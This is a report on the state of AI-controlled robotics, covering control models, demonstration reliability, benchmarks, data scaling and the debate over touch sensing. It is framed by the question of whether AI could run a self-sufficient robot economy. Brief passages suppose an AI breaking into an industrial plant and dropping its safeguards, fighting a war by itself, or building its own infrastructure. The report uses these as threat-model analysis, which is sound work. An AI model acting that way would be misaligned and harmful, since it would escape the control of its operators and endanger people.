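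3. The robot control model receives the latest image and the instruction to pick up the mug by its handle. Its output might be a movement three centimetres forward and one down, with a slight turn of the wrist and the fingers still open.
4. Ordinary software works out which joint angles will put the hand there, and the motors turn.
5. The camera takes another picture. If the mug has slid, the next movement allows for that, and the loop repeats until the fingers close on the handle.
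6. The language model checks that the hand is holding the mug, then starts the next step or tries again.

Recognizing when a step is finished is harder than it looks, and a robot that can't do it will keep pouring into a full cup. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planning model identified when steps were finished with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

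A legged robot needs much faster commands to stay on its feet than to plan where to go. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put the rate needed to control such a robot's joints directly at about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced one every two and a half to five seconds. Engineers therefore usually train a separate controller to walk and use the language model only to tell it where to go.

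Robot control models learn mostly from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while the system records the camera images and the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says a person does the task this way hundreds of times before training starts. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy arrangement, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With a messier arrangement and 3,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time.

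Human demonstrations are slow to collect, so companies also use other sources of training data. Rivière and Denain mention 1X, which derives movements from a model trained to generate video, and SkildAI, which trains in simulation on many robot bodies. Robots can also learn by trial and error in simulation, where software can score millions of attempts without breaking any hardware. Most systems for hard tasks combine such broad training with extra practice on the specific task.

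### Six checks on a demonstration

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot control model on November 10, 2026. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes the accompanying factory trial. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and five-fingered hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

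This was a real factory and a useful job, but the figure is hard to interpret. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, the number of trials, or the speed of the line. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 trials could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to between about 95% and 97%.

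Six questions will sort out most robot demonstrations. The examples are from Rivière and Denain's review unless another source is named.

- Was a person steering? 1X has shown its Neo humanoid watering plants, apparently by teleoperation. Loki Robotics' cleaning machines have worked eight-hour shifts for months, but people took over remotely in many unusual cases.
- How many attempts were there? In September trials described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 and a puzzle piece into its slot twice out of 20. A video of one success at each would make them look equally easy.
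- Was the setting new? A robot from the company Physical Intelligence opened a lockbox and a door with keys. It turned each key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training covered those particular locks.
- How long did it run? A thirty-second clip can't show what happens in the second hour.
- What did people do before, during and after? Zippy's robot arms cook meat, but in the demonstrations a person had already peeled and cut the ingredients. When a Berkeley robot built a simple shelf, a human drove all the screws.
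- At what speed? Companies often show bedroom tidying at up to ten times the real speed.

Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for being slow by working twenty hours a day. That holds for a robot three times slower than a person, which would do nearly seven hours of human work in that time, but one ten times slower would do only two hours of it.

The same questions show how much more there is to learn from two less glamorous demonstrations than from the Mercedes-Benz trial.

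| Check | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Figure humanoid sorting parcels | DYNA-1 folding napkins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 96%, number of trials undisclosed | About 95% | 99.4% of more than 850 |
| Length of run | Undisclosed | One hour, uncut | 24 hours |
| Human help during the run | Company says it ran autonomously | Robot recovered from its own errors | None |
| Speed | Undisclosed | About a quarter of an average worker's | About 60% of human speed |
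| Variety | Loose metal brackets at two plants | Boxes and plastic packages | Napkins only |

The napkin-folding robot has the best evidence but the narrowest job. DYNA Robotics, which makes it, later folded over 200,000 towels for paying clients in three months, with 99% accepted. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage one. Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists indicate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%.

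### Why 96% is far from 99.9%

Most useful jobs have many steps, and a robot is much less likely to complete all of them than any one of them. If it succeeds at each step 96% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.96^20, or about 44%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 98%. Even 99.9% is too low for long jobs, since the chance of completing 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

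Errors are rarely independent. A robot might handle clean brackets perfectly and do badly on a greasy batch. If half of its runs used clean parts and had no errors, and the other half had a 92% success rate per step, the average would still be 96%. The chance of completing 20 steps without an error would then be about 59%. When errors cluster, more runs finish without any, but the runs that do have errors tend to have more of them.

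Retrying helps more. A robot that notices every failure and gets one more try, again with a 96% chance of success, raises its success per step to 99.84% and its chance of finishing 20 steps to 97%. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of finishing is about 66%. The planner's check at the end of each step is therefore as important as precise movement. Retrying doesn't help when the failure can't be undone, as with a smashed glass or a stripped screw.

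The same numbers determine how many people a factory's robots still need. At six brackets a minute, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time would fail about every four minutes, and somebody would have to stand nearby. At 99.9%, it would fail about every two hours and 45 minutes, so one person could look after many robots. The factory could remove that person only if the robots recovered from nearly every failure themselves or had other robots do it.

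### General language models at the controls

Until this autumn, language models without a robot control model were nearly useless for moving a robot arm. In Berman and colleagues' July study, the best one completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, and many completed none, even though the simulation paused while the models computed their responses. None could get a humanoid robot up from the floor.

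Results improved a lot when the language model supervised a robot control model, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, every language model did worse than the control model alone, because they kept overruling its good suggestions. The control model failed completely on three new tasks by itself, but Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest language model in that test, completed a significant share of them while supervising it. A general model's knowledge seems most useful on unfamiliar tasks, where robots are also weakest.

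GPT-6 Astra, released in September, surprised roboticists by steering the gripper well without any control model. Williams reports that it briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models. But it paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on board a robot.

Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did better still. The robotics company XDOF tested it on a real two-armed robot, running each of 16 tasks 30 times, and people labelled the grasping mistakes and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts, and tied the knot.

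Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) ran a harder test, though only in simulation. The firm gave each language model control of a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

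GPT-6.2 Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which accounts for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks it succeeded 21 times out of 60. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes onto the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Figure's humanoid, using a control model trained for the purpose, had already loaded a real dishwasher by February, although it couldn't handle cutlery.

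Specialised models' advantage in handling objects also appears in RoboColiseum, another simulated test. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat a specialised one at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

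Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in a version of RoboDojo. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. These figures appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $11.50.

Playground, which evaluates robot models for companies, also tracks five benchmarks that date back to January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. If the pace since September lasted another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. Most of the recent jump came from two models released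 within eight days of each other, so it is too early to know which pace to expect. These results go out of date within months, and Berman and colleagues' July figures already understate what language models can do.

### New homes and new objects

A robot trained in one kitchen may fail in the next because the drawers stick or the plates are a different shape. Rivière and Denain consider this the main obstacle to wider use, and advise readers to assume that a skill doesn't carry over unless somebody has shown that it does.

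The best evidence that AI can control robots in unfamiliar places comes from Physical Intelligence. The company trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, then had it tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes it had never seen. It did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. A later version folded 50 new items of clothing in a new home. In the company's tests, it succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans.

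Outside laundry and tidying, there was little such evidence by February. Nobody had shown a robot watering plants in a second home, let alone cooking from a new recipe. Google DeepMind's later results show fast progress on particular skills, at least in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model had never managed either. It took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for the earlier model.

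Repairs are the tasks that matter most for self-sufficient AI. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives July results for a humanoid with the previous model, which unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in 36% of the time. Taking things apart is usually easier than putting them together. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, a job much like servicing a data centre. The closest example was at the battery maker CATL, which says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Those packs come down a production line, so the socket's approximate position is always known in advance.

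### How well the models see

Many of these failures start with a mistake about what the camera shows. In Berman and colleagues' trials with a real four-legged robot, one model detected a small trash can straight ahead but placed it safely off to the left, so the robot walked into it and dragged it a couple of metres. Another model mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target, and the robot charged at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full lap of the office hallways.

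Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined the same weakness without robots in *Humanity's First Exam*, which gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text. Still, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of a question. The 86% is more relevant to robots, which have to look thousands of times a day.

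Some of the models' visual mistakes would be especially troublesome for a robot hand. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive visual reasoning, sorts the models' errors by type. Letting the models work in repeated steps, as agents, cut misjudged sizes, distances and fits from 137 to 105. But the cases where they took two things that overlapped in a flat picture to be lined up in space only fell from 102 to 101. A robot that made this mistake could close its fingers in front of a mug instead of around it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on reading, counting, tracking and similar skills, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

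A little extra information can make up for much of this. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper's camera image to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten handling tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contained similar information for the whole image, made little difference. An engineer who wants a capable robot can therefore add sensors and software now, without waiting for a model that sees as well as a person.

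### Machines that need no hands

Moving around is much easier for AI than handling things. A robot can be ten centimetres off course as it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This is why driverless taxis already carry passengers while household robots remain mostly in the laboratory. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless haul trucks that work continuously at remote mines with minimal oversight. Small submarines inspect pipes and cables on their own at depths of up to 300 metres. Drones deliver food in a few American towns. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had to fly itself on all 72 of its flights on Mars because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

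These machines replace drivers, pilots and divers, but people still repair the trucks, and the submarines run out of battery after about two hours. A mine with driverless trucks is partly automated, but it is still far from the mine Cotra imagines, where robots also do the maintenance.

Laboratories are further along than homes, because people can design the room around the machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory where GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, and after more than 36,000 different mixtures the cost had fallen by 40%. People still handled the supplies of reagents. The experiment shows that a scientist is no longer needed at every step between a computer file and a physical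 experiment, but making a virus involves different steps, and the experiment doesn't show that a machine could do them all.

AI systems that run laboratory robots can be worse at interpreting results than at handling materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) reanalyzed the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as intended, but the software had misidentified the resulting compounds.

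In war, autonomy has spread first to the final part of a drone's flight. Radio jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot near the target, so Ukrainian forces use software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way by camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. People still built, charged, transported and launched the drones, and picked the targets. Letting software choose the target would not require much better hardware, since the drone already has the camera and the explosive. An AI that tried to fight a war by itself would have more trouble building, charging and transporting drones than flying them.

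Industrial control is the oldest case and needs the least new equipment, because the pumps and valves already respond to software. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and adjusted the cooling itself, saving about 30% of the energy on average. In 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR had an AI run the valves of a distillation column for 35 days without a person adjusting them. In both cases, people chose the AI's task and would still have been needed for physical repairs, such as replacing a broken pump.

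The same language model can therefore be harmless in one system and powerful in another. Berman and colleagues warn that tests of a model by itself will understate what it can do with a good controller to command. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicts that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot and any device connected to the internet, although slow responses and poor reliability still make that risky for critical equipment. The operators of Google's cooling system set limits on it and could take back control at any time. An AI that had broken into a plant would have no reason to keep such safeguards.

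## Find out whether the software or the body is holding robots back

A robot may drop a plate because its software produced a bad grip or because its fingers can't feel the plate slipping. The difference matters for any forecast because a company can send an improved control model to every compatible robot overnight. For a better sensor or a tougher hand, somebody has to invent the part, set up a factory to make it, and fit it to each robot.

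Cotra and Lee disagree about whether software or hardware is the bigger problem. Cotra leans toward thinking that humanoid robots' software is worse than their hardware, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so if she is right, a better model could make all of them useful at once. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because robot hands are much cruder than ours and the machines cost too much and break too soon. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence agree with Cotra in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, but their company makes robot software, so they have a stake in the answer.

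### Brooks's case for touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that robot companies are training their machines on the wrong information. His earlier companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and factory arms, and his current one makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake too.

He starts with the human hand. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

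Brooks then argues that the great successes of machine learning relied on data that people had found ways to prepare, although they are often credited to feeding raw data into a large network. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and sort each slice into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed to send intelligible voices down telephone lines. Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns all over the picture, a design inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models use text, which people invented to record speech, and software first splits it into words and parts of words. In each case somebody already knew which signals contained the information that mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

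Robot companies mostly record what a camera can see. Figure announced that it would teach its humanoids from first-person video of people doing chores, and Tesla's workers wear five cameras on helmets and backpacks. Even in teleoperation, the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained this way were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel.

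Brooks concludes that more recordings of the same kind won't produce dexterity. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity, and he calls it fantasy to think they could replace human manual workers "any time within decades".

Brooks's account of human touch is well supported, but it doesn't show that a robot needs the same senses. The woman with numb fingertips lit the match, though slowly, so a person can lose a lot of touch information and still finish. Her case doesn't prove that a robot could learn the task without touch, because she had a lifetime of practice and could feel with the rest of her hand. Brooks also recalls that almost everyone, himself included, expected language models to need some experience of the world that words describe, but they became fluent without it.

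A robot might also use senses that people don't have. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, mentions the argument that self-driving cars make up for their cameras' shortcomings with lidar and radar, and that a robot hand could likewise combine a pressure sensor with infrared. When a reader suggested something similar, Brooks replied that he had no objection to such solutions and was saying only that ordinary colour cameras wouldn't be enough by themselves. He also praises an MIT device in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the forces on its joints, while the robot's touch sensors record the contact. So Brooks objects to a particular way of training robots, which companies could change.

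Touch would be hardest to replace where a camera can't see. Brooks's example is finding the right object in the inside pocket of a bag. Repair work involves many similar problems, such as finding a loose connector behind a panel.

### Fragile hands and heavy legs

Robot hands also have to last. Industry still relies mainly on the parallel gripper, a 1960s design with two flat fingers that open and close. The German company Schunk sells over a thousand varieties. Brooks says no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, despite decades of attempts.

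Hands with many joints exist, and a research robot described below uses a pair made by Sharpa with 22 independent movements each. Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to its humanoid, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter from early 2026. Figure is one of the two companies Brooks criticised for relying on video, so this moves it some way toward his position. But Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are still much worse than cameras, and also more expensive and delicate. Neither he nor Brooks gives a price for a touch-sensitive hand or says how many hours one lasts.

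How long a robot hand lasts matters a great deal if robots have to make and fit each other's spare parts. Suppose making and fitting one new hand takes 50 hours of robot labour, including the work on its materials. If hands last 1,000 working hours, a two-handed robot needs 100 hours of labour for replacement hands for every 1,000 hours it works, which a robot economy could sustain. If hands last only 100 hours, replacing them takes all the robots' labour.

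Brooks's other worry about the body is that large walking robots are dangerous. People walk partly by storing energy in springy tendons, but present humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to move their legs quickly into place to keep their balance. If the robot falls anyway, the fast-moving metal can badly injure anyone nearby. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its motors need at least eight times the energy to make the same correction. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

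This could keep humanoids out of homes and hospitals for years, and so lead companies to build fewer of them. It would matter much less to AI systems that had no people to protect. Even now, a factory can put its robots behind a fence or use wheeled ones.

### Holson's household challenges

In his essay, Brooks pointed readers to 15 household challenges that Holson had just published. Holson chose tasks because he thought robots couldn't do them with cameras and simple grippers. He expected the hardest to take a year or more.

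Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, using two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Its robots spread peanut butter, turned a sock inside out and used a key. The model can estimate force from a wrist camera, which shows the rubber fingertips and the object bending as they press together. Holson admits he was wrong to think that several of these tasks would need force sensing or many-fingered hands. He cut his estimate of the time until useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

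Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after training on less than nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same recordings, but without the first model's earlier training on robot data. It never completed a task. The robot bodies were the same, so the software accounts for the whole difference.

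The robot's body prevented it from doing two of the hardest tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. Brooks had singled out two of Holson's challenges as examples, hanging up a dress shirt with an inside-out sleeve and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. The robot cleaned its gripper but couldn't do the shirt because of the gripper's width. Physical Intelligence expected to solve the sleeve problem with its next gripper, without waiting for artificial skin.

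These results are strong evidence against the claim that robots can't do delicate work without touch. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's wider claim about human-level dexterity. He had complained that robot hands perform one practised task but don't generalize, and Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each task. Holson adds that each step toward handling new places and objects seems to take about ten times as much data.

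### What more data buys

If more data reliably makes robots better, companies can buy progress and forecasters can project it from past results. Researchers call this relationship between data and performance a scaling law. Language models had followed scaling laws for years before anyone had enough robot data to look for them in robotics.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the kind of data that Brooks distrusts. They trained a control model on up to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, along with software estimates of their wrist and finger positions. The recordings contained no touch data. They then gave the model a few teleoperated demonstrations and had a robot with Sharpa hands try five tasks, such as taking one card from a tight deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

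The robot's average score for task completion rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were leveling off. The model's error in predicting human hand movements on new videos also fell steadily, following L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. Each doubling of the data lowered the error by about 0.002.

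A squared error can't fall below zero, so that line has to flatten before it gets there. Zheng and colleagues describe D as a number of hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if D is in thousands of hours. In that case, the line would reach zero at roughly three million hours. The task completion score also gives partial credit. In a task that involved moving fruit with tongs, a robot that only picked up the tongs scored 0.4.

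Results over a larger range of data show how much more data each further gain can require. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a model's average score was 0.28 without any earlier robot training, 0.47 after 100,000 robot demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The tenfold increase from 100,000 to a million removed only about a fifth of the remaining shortfall. If that rate continued, a score of 0.9 would require more than a trillion demonstrations, which is more than any company could ever collect.

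Training on a wider variety of objects can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks in a new place, with 16 objects that were not in the training data. Training on more kinds of object consistently improved the results, though by less each time. In the rubbish task, halving the number of demonstrations made policies trained on four objects noticeably worse, but made little difference to those trained on 16.

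The company Generalist has gone furthest in scale. It trains its control models on recordings from cheap devices that people wear or hold as they work, so it doesn't need a robot for each hour of data. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings and a steady fall in prediction error as the data grew. A model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) soon stopped improving, while models with six or seven billion continued to improve.

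By April 2026 Generalist had half a million hours of data and a new model, GEN-1. The company reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with an average of 64% for the previous model and 19% for a model without the earlier training. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data to learn each task. In one run the robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times without human help. If none of those attempts failed, the true failure rate on that task was probably below one in 600. These are the company's own tests on simple, repetitive jobs, and it says that other tasks fell short of 99%.

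Generalist also found that its recordings show faster and more fluid movements than teleoperation does, partly because a person steering a robot can't feel the forces. People wearing Generalist's devices can feel what they are handling, so their sense of touch affects the movements the model copies, even where nobody has recorded the touch itself. That may be one reason Brooks's argument has turned out too pessimistic about recordings of people.

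In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded an average of 59% of the time across ten short tasks, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Five minutes of data and a brief round of training raised that to 83%. Robots running an economy would constantly face new jobs, so learning a task in minutes may matter more than a few percentage points of reliability on an old one.

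### Where more data stops helping

Tight fits are harder. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, c is the tightest clearance that the system can approach, and m and n are constants fitted to the task. As P gets close to c, the fraction becomes enormous and so does N. By their fitted curve, halving the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres multiplied the demonstrations needed for a 50% success rate by about eight. At the limit of 2.35 millimetres, no amount of data would be enough.

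The limit changed when Xu and colleagues changed the system. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the wrist camera and fell to 1.27 with cleaner demonstrations. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and nearly always succeeded. The cleaner ones came from a program that pushed the peg straight in and failed half the time, and they trained only on its successes. Despite its higher success rate, the cautious program produced worse training data because its corrections were hard to interpret from the images.

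So a robot that has stopped improving might need a camera or better examples, and its failures alone wouldn't show which. Both changes here were easy to make. But the best precision reached was one millimetre, on an easier version of the task, and much industrial assembly needs finer precision than that. Xu and colleagues ran all of this in simulation, where a robot never gets dirty or worn. They also point out that older control methods achieve high precision without training data, by calculating the movement from a model of the robot and its surroundings. An AI that could use these methods for the last few millimetres wouldn't have to learn that part of the movement.

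### The 100,000-year gap

Robots learn from far less data than language models do. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported as of August 2025 contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he says, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much data as ChatGPT.

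Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. He considers several ways to close the gap:

- Simulation works well for flying and walking. It works badly for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or in how a material bends can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it.
- YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.
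- Robots that do useful work can record it as they go. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages.

He prefers the last option and thinks companies should get robots working sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among leading roboticists over whether to rely on conventional engineering or on more data.

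Generalist's half a million hours of data equal 57 years, so the gap shrank from a factor of 100,000 to less than 2,000 within eight months of Goldberg's article. In late 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per year. Collecting 100,000 years' worth would take around 1,700 years at that pace, or a little over ten if the pace doubled every year.

But nobody knows whether a capable robot needs 100,000 years of data. Goldberg chose the figure because language models used that much, but robot models now start from networks that can already recognize everyday objects. He also assumed that the data had to include a robot's own motor commands. Zheng and colleagues and Generalist have since shown that recordings of human hands can supply most of the training data. GEN-1 reached 99% on simple tasks with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. Simple tasks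 probably need the least data, so we can't infer from this how much a robot mechanic would need. The result does make the 100,000-year gap a poor basis for a forecast. Generalist's claim that robotics is no longer limited by data is also too strong, since its own models were still improving as it added more.

### Cheap robots with poor hands

Lee thinks that if very cheap and reliable humanoids existed in large numbers, they could do most tasks even with poor hands, though people might have to redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something" to compensate. This concession matters more for self-sufficient AI than for household robots. He says a rapid rise in the number of these humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong about the timeline.

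Brooks describes a case where this has already happened. Suction cups have become so common in warehouses that shippers have changed their packaging to suit them, and suction is now the fastest and easiest way to pick up many soft parcels. He also expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, with wheels, varying numbers of arms, and many with grippers or suction cups instead of hands. But he is pessimistic about machines that can step into any human job without changes to the workplace. An AI population wouldn't need to hang up shirts, and it could build new power stations and factories with connectors that are easy for robots to use and plenty of room to reach them.

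Rivière and Denain describe a view on which factories have already given most repetitive physical work to specialised machines and kept people for judgement, so better robot hands would be useful but wouldn't transform much. If that is right, industry depends less on dexterity than the household tests suggest. Repairs would still require it, because they usually involve faults the designer didn't plan for.

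Redesigning equipment also takes time, because someone has to replace or adapt the existing power stations and factories before a clumsy robot can run them. Lee's concession therefore shortens the wait for a good robot hand but adds the work of rebuilding the machines the robot is meant to operate.

### Put a person at the controls

The most direct test is to let a skilled person steer the robot, so that the person and the AI use the same arms, grippers and motors. If the person can do a job that the AI can't, the body is good enough for that job and the software is holding the robot back.

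Many of the results above include a version of this test, because engineers train robots on successful demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely. People used Zheng and colleagues' robot to operate the syringe and separate the cards before the model learned to do either. They also steered Physical Intelligence's robots through the tasks on which the model later averaged 52%. So for most of what roboticists are now attempting, the body can do the job at least some of the time, but the AI can't yet do it as reliably. Software has also produced large gains on the same hardware, as when GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success rate in XDOF's tests. These results support Cotra's view for tabletop tasks that take a few minutes.

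In a fair test, the operator should see only what the robot's cameras show. Brooks notes that operators can often see the robot and the objects directly, which gives them more information. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an operator may do badly when the controls are slow or transmit no sense of force, and a model that runs on the robot wouldn't have that problem. GEN-1, for example, already works faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks. The operator should therefore have weeks to practise, and the experimenter should record how often and how fast the operator succeeds, since one good attempt is easy to get.

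Teleoperation doesn't test durability, because a person can steer a robot perfectly for an afternoon even if its hands will fail within a month. Other observations can help assess durability.

| Observation | Points to software | Points to the body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A practised person steers the robot through its own cameras | The person succeeds where the AI fails | The person fails too |
| Existing robots get a new model | They succeed at many more tasks | Little changes |
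| The same model gets touch sensors or a better hand | Little changes, even after retraining | It succeeds at many more tasks |
| Training data increase tenfold | Errors continue to fall | Errors level off until someone adds a sensor |
| Robots work unattended for months | Most stoppages follow bad decisions | Most stoppages follow worn or broken parts |

Holson's newer challenges, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, would suit such tests. They include catching an egg thrown from three feet away, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover, and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Several tasks from the first round also remain open, such as peeling an orange without a tool and using a key with one hand. If operators using today's grippers can do most of these tasks, better models could soon do them too. If even experts can't hold the book and turn its pages, roboticists will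 need a different hand.

To judge how long that hand might take, Cotra suggests asking whether engineers could build a great one with $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem is cost, which usually falls as factories make more of something. If not, somebody still has to make a discovery, and production curves can't be used to predict when that will happen.

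## Estimate the time from a working machine to millions of them

Suppose engineers build the missing hand, and a laboratory shows a robot that can do any physical job a person can. A robot-run economy would need very large numbers of these robots, and new machines have often taken decades to become common. The deployment lag is the time between the first working machine and having enough of them in use to matter. It is the strongest argument for a long timeline, because it applies even if the software turns out to be easy.

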